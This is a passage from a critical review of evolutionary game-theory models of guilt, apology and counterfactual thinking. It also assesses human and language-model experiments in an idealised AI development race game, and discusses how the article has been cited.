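| **Social guilt** | 11 − κ | 0 | 9 − κ | 9 − κ |

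In the test for risk-dominance, a player with non-social guilt earns a total of (9 − κ) + (−9 − κ), or −2κ, against one of its own kind and one defector. A defector earns 18 against the same two, so it does better whatever the value of κ. With social guilt, the player earns 9 − κ against the same kinds of opponent and a defector earns 0, so social guilt wins if κ is below 9. In the 2017 simulations, defectors took over at every guilt cost tested when guilt was non-social, while social guilt did well at an intermediate cost.

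Guilt can also be too weak to stop defection. Some players in the model feel guilty but keep defecting, losing κ each round to save c. If κ is less than c, this is worthwhile, just as it is worthwhile to keep making apologies that cost less than c.

Noticing what a partner feels takes effort, which the 2017 paper ignored. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2025), in *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*, added a cost for it, here written σ, and put both kinds of guilt into the same population. Their six strategies are cooperators, defectors, and four kinds of guilt-prone player, who may be social or non-social and may reform or go on defecting. For ten rounds with b = 2 and c = 1, reforming players with social guilt are risk-dominant over

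- defectors if κ + 11σ < 9;
- non-social players who feel guilty but go on defecting if κ > 1 + σ/9;
- social players who feel guilty but go on defecting if κ + σ > 1.

*Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023), an earlier version, gives the payoffs that explain the 11 in the first condition. A player with social guilt loses σ once against another of the same kind, but in all ten rounds against a defector who feels no guilt. If σ is 0.1, κ must lie between about 1.01 and 7.9. If σ is 0.5, the range shrinks to between 1.06 and 3.5, and at 0.72 it disappears.

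Even within this range, social guilt does not last in a well-mixed population. When κ + σ is above 1, plain cooperators are risk-dominant over players with social guilt, and so are players with non-social guilt, who get the same cooperation without incurring σ. Defectors can then displace either of these two groups, and players with social guilt can displace the defectors. This cycle may explain why social guilt and cooperation peaked when κ was close to c, where guilt is just strong enough to work and plain cooperators have little advantage.

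Non-social guilt died out in well-mixed populations but could survive on networks. On a square grid of 900 players with four neighbours each, some players with non-social guilt remained when σ was 0.1 or more and κ was moderate. On networks of 1,000 players in which a few had very many connections, they became common across the whole range of costs when b was 4. They survived in clusters with other guilt-prone players, where fewer defectors could reach them. Pereira and colleagues write that guilt-prone agents must consider whether their partners can express guilt to be viable, but the later network results limit that claim to well-mixed populations.

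High cooperation in these models can also hide a large loss of welfare, because guilt lowers the payoff of those who feel it. On the grid, with b = 2 and σ at or near zero, social guilt dominated for κ from about 1 to 8. At κ = 8, two guilt-prone players cooperate in nine rounds out of ten, but each ends up with only 1 point, whereas two plain cooperators would earn 10 each.

### Guilt that others can fake

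In all these guilt models, players with social guilt read their partners correctly, and no defector fakes remorse. *When It's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018) makes such faking central. The paper comes from outside the group, though its title page lists Pereira as editor and Martinez-Vaquero as one of two reviewers.

In their game, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Guilt-prone players cooperate until the partner defects, apologise for their own mistakes, and forgive anyone whose apology convinces them. If they are not convinced, they defect for the rest of the encounter. Fakers always defect and always apologise, and each fake apology succeeds with probability p.

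An apology needs to cost less when guilt is harder to fake. Rosenstock and O'Connor ran 10,000 simulations from different starting mixtures to estimate how likely guilt was to take over, with errors in 1% of moves and encounters averaging 20 rounds. When fakers succeeded 95% of the time, guilt did best at an apology cost of 0.4. When they succeeded 90% of the time, the best cost was 0.2. When faking was harder still, any cost only hurt the guilty.

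These costs are well below the 1 point that a player gains by defecting, whereas in the 2015 model an apology had to cost more than that gain to work. The two results are compatible because a sufficient payment always bought forgiveness in the 2015 model, so price was the only protection against fakers. Here, with p at 95%, a faker has only a 36% chance of making 20 apologies without being caught, and being caught ends the cooperation. Both models therefore support the idea that apologies need protection from cheats, though a high price is only one way to provide it.

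Rosenstock and O'Connor are also more careful in interpreting such results. They define "guilt-prone" players by behaviour, and infer only that an emotion which causes this behaviour would be useful under the same conditions. They acknowledge that the strategy combines apologising with forgiving, and that they have not explained how the two came to be linked. Unconditional defection is always stable in their model, so guilt spreads only from some starting points.

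### Counterfactual thinking and the stag hunt

In the models described so far, players change strategy by copying others. *Counterfactual thinking in cooperation dynamics* (Pereira and Santos, 2019) compares this with counterfactual thinking, in which players consider what they would have earned had they acted differently. It uses the stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is worthwhile only if enough players do it. In the two-player version, hunters who go after a stag together get 4 each, a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing, and hunting hare always brings 3, so each hunter does best by making the same choice as the other.

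In the group version, each member can contribute c to a common pot. If at least M do, the pot is multiplied by F and shared equally among all N members. Otherwise the contributions are lost. The table shows one group with N = 6, M = 3, F = 5 and c = 1.

| Contributors | Each contributor earns | Each defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2.33 | 3.33 |

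When two people contribute, an imitator sees that defectors earn 0 and contributors −1, and copies the defectors. A defector who thinks counterfactually sees that a third contribution would have earned them 1.5. With three contributors, an imitator would still copy the defectors, who earn 2.5 against 1.5. A contributor who thinks counterfactually keeps contributing, because defecting would have cut their payoff from 1.5 to 0. Counterfactual thinking can also work against cooperation, because when only two people contribute, each of them would have done better by defecting.

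This one-group example exaggerates the difference between the two ways of learning. Pereira and Santos model a population of 50 in which groups of six form at random, with F = 5.5, and players compare average payoffs over many groups. Contributors count towards the threshold in their own groups, so they are in successful groups more often than the example suggests, and imitators sometimes copy them. With these settings, the paper's formulas imply that cooperation tends to grow once 17 of the 50 contribute among imitators, or 12 among counterfactual thinkers.

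Insight does not account for all of this advantage. When fewer than 15 others contribute, a defector would on average have lost by contributing. Cooperation can still grow from 12 contributors because decisions are noisy and there are many more defectors than contributors who could change their minds. Unlike imitators, counterfactual thinkers can also become contributors without first meeting one.

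Pereira and Santos then mixed the two ways of learning and found that a "tiny" share of counterfactual thinking was enough to make a population of imitators highly cooperative. They show this on a graph without giving a percentage. Counterfactual thinking made little difference when no coordination was needed (M = 1). A contributor then gets back 5.5/6, or about 0.92, of each unit paid in, so both ways of learning lead to defection.

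These players need to know what they would have earned from the action they did not take, which Pereira and Santos call a strong assumption. The players also consider only their own payoffs, and the model contains no guilt or blame. The model therefore shows how self-interested people might coordinate better, but it does not directly support the review article's suggestion that counterfactual thinking would improve prisoners' moral sensibilities.

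### Are these capacities necessary?

Each capacity raised cooperation in at least one model. However, several models also produce cooperation without the relevant capacity, which counts against Pereira and colleagues' claim that moral capacities are necessary. Agreements backed by revenge worked without apology, and imitators in the stag hunt keep cooperating if enough of them start out cooperating.

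The networks provide a clearer case of cooperation without guilt. Cimpeanu and colleagues found that when b was 4, plain cooperators, who never feel guilt, dominated the square grid over a wide range of costs. The more uneven networks also sustained some cooperation without guilt in some conditions. Cooperators on a network can survive by interacting mostly with one another.

In a well-mixed population, guilt seems necessary for cooperation only because of the strategies the modellers included. Without the guilt-prone strategies, only unconditional cooperators and defectors remain, and the defectors win. The guilt models leave out tit-for-tat, a standard strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. Over ten rounds with b = 2 and c = 1, tit-for-tat earns 10 against itself and −1 against a defector, while a defector earns 2 against tit-for-tat and 0 against another defector. The totals are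 9 and 2, so tit-for-tat is risk-dominant over defectors without any guilt.

Rosenstock and O'Connor say that nothing in their models suggests guilt is necessary. They compare guilt to the giraffe's long neck, which evolved for reaching trees although giraffes could have found other ways to eat. They argue that, since people do feel guilt, a model is useful if it identifies conditions under which the benefits of guilt could have outweighed its disadvantages.

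## Tests with people and language models, and the article's reception

Pereira and colleagues write that experimental psychology and the law confirm their result that an apology restores cooperation only if it costs the offender enough. The apology experiments they cite support this less clearly than they suggest.

### Costly and free apologies

Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009), in *Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?*, argued that people who value a relationship will give up more to save it than people who only want to exploit it. Suppose exploiting a partner once earns 2 points, cooperating earns 1 point per round, and the relationship would last nine more rounds on average. An exploiter will not give up more than 2 points for forgiveness, while a cooperator will give up as many as 9. An apology that requires giving up between 2 and 9 points therefore shows that the person apologizing is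 a cooperator.

In three experiments with Japanese students, they tested whether victims respond to such costs. In the first, 60 students imagined that a friend had borrowed their electronic dictionary and returned it a week late. Those whose friend apologised and bought them lunch rated the apology as more sincere than those who received only an apology, by 0.88 standard deviations. In the second, with 77 students, the cost brought the victim no benefit. In one scenario, the friend changed a flight to apologise sooner. The difference in rated sincerity was 1.04 standard deviations.

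In the third experiment, 42 students believed that a partner, who did not actually exist, had kept 800 of 1,000 yen and given them 200. All then received the message "I am sorry but I had no choice". Half believed the partner had sent it for free, and half believed the partner had paid the experimenter 500 yen to send it. Students again rated the costly apology as more sincere. Only 1 of the 21 who received it replied with a complaint, compared with 7 of the 21 who received the free one. Ohtsubo and Watanabe report p = 0.022 for the difference in complaints, using a one-sided test. A two-sided test gives about 0.045, which is fairly weak evidence.

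Apologies also seem more sincere when the apologiser chooses to bear the inconvenience. In a follow-up, students rated the sincerity of a friend who had waited an hour outside their workplace to apologise at 4.67 out of 5, compared with 3.41 for a friend who had lost an hour to a train accident.

These experiments mostly measured how sincere an apology seemed, whereas the models depend on whether the victim forgives and cooperates again. Ohtsubo and Watanabe warn against equating the two. They expect an apology that involves no sacrifice to be enough when the victim has a lot to gain from the relationship and little to lose. Ohtsubo and Higuchi later reported the result stated in their title, *Apology Cost Is More Strongly Associated With Perceived Sincerity Than Forgiveness*.

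An offender's intention can matter more than the cost of the apology. In a laboratory experiment reported in *On the acceptance of apologies*, Fischbacher and Utikal (2013) found that victims punished apologisers less than non-apologisers when it was unclear whether the offence was deliberate. When the offence was clearly deliberate, they punished apologisers much more than those who stayed silent. In a 2010 version of the paper, Fischbacher and Utikal called an apology "a strong and cheap device" for repairing relationships. Their results fit the idea that apologies help people to recover from mistakes, but contrast with the 2015 apology model, in which a large enough payment always buys forgiveness, even for a deliberate offence.

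The clearest evidence against the claim comes from *The Power of Apology* (Abeler, Calaki and colleagues, 2009), a field experiment that Pereira and colleagues list among their references. A firm selling goods on the German eBay site asked 632 customers who had left neutral or negative ratings to withdraw them. It randomly either apologised to each customer or offered them €2.50 or €5. Of the customers who got an apology, 44.8% withdrew their rating, compared with 19.3% of those offered €2.50 and 22.9% of those offered €5. The average purchase cost about €23, so €5 was a substantial offer.

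The experiment does not isolate the effect of apologising. The apology email also gave a reason for the bad service, while the emails offering money contained no apology and asked for the customer's account details. No group received only the request.

Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that only costly apologies work, if that claim is about how people react. The firm's €5 is closer than its kind words to the payment that counts as an apology in the 2015 model, yet it did worse. Cheap apologies could still fail in the long run, as the model predicts, because cheats profit from them by offending repeatedly, and Abeler and colleagues observed only the response to a single email. They suggest that an apology may trigger a habit of forgiving that people find hard to override, which a persistent cheat could exploit.

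Money was more effective in a later and much larger experiment. Halperin, Ho, List and Muir studied about 1.5 million Uber customers whose rides had been late in *Toward an understanding of the economics of apologies* (2019). The most effective apology came with a coupon for a future trip, and repeated apologies could be worse than none.

### Counterfactual thinking in prisoners

The article's proposal to train prisoners in counterfactual thinking is based partly on research with prisoners. Pereira and colleagues report that programmes encouraging prisoners to imagine better outcomes, focusing on their crimes, arrests, convictions and sentences, increased self-blame and guilt. The article gives no sample size, comparison group or effect size. None of the 63 works in its reference list mentions prisoners in the title, and the most likely source is an edited book, *The Psychology of Counterfactual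 Thinking* (2005).

Pereira and colleagues expect such training to speed up parole and improve behaviour after release, but they cite no data on what prisoners did after release. Prisoners may also blame themselves more without feeling more remorse. For example, a prisoner who imagines how an arrest might have gone better may conclude that the mistake was getting caught. To support the proposal, researchers would have to compare reoffending among prisoners who had the training and similar prisoners who did not.

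### People in the AI race game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned the theoretical AI race into a game for people. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and paired them as rival companies. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 0.2 chance of ending after each round from the fifth on, which gives an average of nine rounds.

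The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them. Players also earned points in each round. If both played safe, each got 1 point, and if both played unsafe, each got 2. If only one played unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6.

Players who won or tied after developing unsafely risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 0.10, 0.60 or 0.90, depending on the group. For example, if a winner was unsafe in three of nine rounds at a maximum risk of 0.60, the probability of a setback was 3/9 × 0.60 = 0.20.

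In the evolutionary model of this game, the dominant strategy at 0.60 is to start with an unsafe move and then copy the rival's last move. At 0.90, the dominant strategy is the same except that the first move is safe. Two players who both follow one of these strategies repeat their opening move for the whole race. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, give the predicted share of unsafe choices as 98.0% at 0.60 and 1.9% at 0.90.

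People showed no such change. After the first round, they acted unsafely 55.8% of the time at 0.60 and 56.4% at 0.90. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered this comparison, recording their hypothesis before they collected the data.

At a risk level of 0.10, the rate was 64.0%. One caption in the paper reverses this difference, apparently by mistake. The difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but Fernández Domingos and Han added the 0.10 group later, after behaviour had differed from the original model's predictions. South Africans made up 69% of that group and only 23% of the 0.60 group. When the analysis accounted for nationality and other personal characteristics, the level of risk had no significant effect.

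The payoffs help explain why even a maximum risk of 0.90 did not deter people. Against a rival who stays safe for nine rounds, a player who also stays safe ties and earns 59. A player who is unsafe once wins the race and earns 110.4, but has a 10% chance of losing it all, which makes the average payoff about 99. This advantage disappears if the rival copies the unsafe move, but a player can't know in advance whether the rival will.

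Fernández Domingos and Han brought the evolutionary model closer to the data by making imitation much noisier. They lowered β, the intensity of selection, from 2 to 0.01. At that value, a player has only a 62% chance of copying someone who earns 50 points more. Since they fitted the value to the results, the better match is not a successful prediction.

The failed prediction shows that the model is a poor guide to what inexperienced people will do. It does not refute the evolutionary account, because each person played only one race and could not copy more successful players over many races.

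In exploratory analyses, which the researchers had not planned, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. This suggests reciprocity, but the rival's last move may not be the cause, because each choice also reflects everything that happened earlier in the race.

The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, the one behind was more likely to turn unsafe (p = 0.048), but this effect was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). Among players who had just been unsafe, the estimates were in the opposite direction, with those further ahead more likely to be unsafe again.

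This experiment is also weak evidence about morality, because setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk. A version in which unsafe development endangered bystanders would test moral motives better.

### Language models in the same game

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues, including Han, reported how seven language models played the two-player game against copies of themselves. The table gives the percentage of unsafe choices at each risk level for the five models with published figures, along with the evolutionary prediction and the human results after the first round.

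| | Maximum risk 0.10 | Maximum risk 0.60 | Maximum risk 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evolutionary model** | 99.2 | 98.0 | 1.9 |
| **People** | 64.0 | 55.8 | 56.4 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 83.8 | 70.8 | 62.6 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 100.0 | 80.1 | 69.9 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100.0 | 72.3 | 53.9 |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 57.7 | 49.6 | 56.7 |
| **GPT-5-nano** | 12.3 | 15.1 | 14.5 |

None of these five models came close to the predicted collapse between 0.60 and 0.90. The three Gemini models became safer as the risk rose, but gradually. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people, but it responded far less to what its rival had just done.

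Of the other two models, Claude Sonnet 5 chose the unsafe option 22% of the time over the first five rounds, and Claude Opus 5 did so 33% of the time. Opus 5 was unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its average implies that it was also nearly always safe at a risk of 0.60, where the evolutionary model predicts unsafe play.

This pattern is the better one for the pair. Two players who are unsafe for nine rounds tie, and each would earn 68 without a setback. At a maximum risk of 0.10, each earns 61.2 on average, slightly more than the 59 each would earn if both played safe. At 0.60, the average falls to 27.2. Pham and colleagues did not establish whether Opus 5 made its choices by any such calculation.

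People also varied more than any of the models. Pham and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to group similar sequences of play and found 11 common patterns. All 11 appeared among the human players, while all of Opus 5's races and 93% of Sonnet 5's fell into two. A researcher who used one language model in place of human participants would therefore miss most of this variety, even if the model's average matched the human one.

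Pham and colleagues also checked whether a language model could follow the game, using 685 test answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37.0% of the time, and the expected payoff only 16.7% of the time. They did not run this test on the seven models, so it remains unclear how well those models could follow the game.

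In the prompt, Pham and colleagues described the company's executive in six ways, from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-taking raised unsafe choices by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. In the earlier experiment with people, the participants' own willingness to take risks, measured with a choice of gambles, had almost no relation to how they played.

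Language models have departed from evolutionary predictions in other games as well. Pham and colleagues cite two studies from 2026. *Payoff Scaling Shapes Cooperation in LLM Agents across Languages*, by Huynh and others including Han, varied the size of the payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperation differed between models and languages, and sometimes moved in the opposite direction from the evolutionary prediction. *Large language models instantiate evolutionarily robust strategies of cooperation*, by Pal and others including Martin Nowak, has a more favourable title, but the models' strategies were still not fully consistent when the game's parameters or description changed.

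Language models learn their behaviour from human writing and their developers' training, not by copying whichever player in a population earns most. Their choices therefore cannot confirm or refute an account of how human guilt or promise-keeping evolved. They are relevant, however, to what Pereira and colleagues suggest for machines, which is that designers could give artificial agents a capacity for guilt so that their behaviour matches human expectations. The race experiments did not test guilt, but they give little reason to assume that a language model will follow a strategy that succeeds in an evolutionary model.

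### Citations and criticism

The article has attracted little attention. Crossref, which counts citations in the reference lists publishers send it, showed five in a record indexed in December 2025, four years after publication. The total includes any self-citations and can miss citations in preprints and books.

The research that the article summarises has had more influence than the article. Fernández Domingos and Han cite four of the earlier papers on AI races that Han and Pereira wrote with others, and Pham and colleagues cite two of them. Neither group cites the article, although Han belongs to both. This is unsurprising, since researchers who need a model or a number will cite the paper that contains it.

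Because Han took part in both studies, neither is an independent test of the race model. The apology experiments in the article's reference list are independent of the models, but they predate the 2015 apology model and were not designed to test it.

There appears to be no published criticism of the article. Fernández Domingos and Han come closest, remarking that earlier AI race models, including Han and Pereira's, often left out the kind of conditional unsafe behaviour they saw in people. The article has few citations, so the lack of criticism probably reflects a lack of readers more than agreement with its claims.
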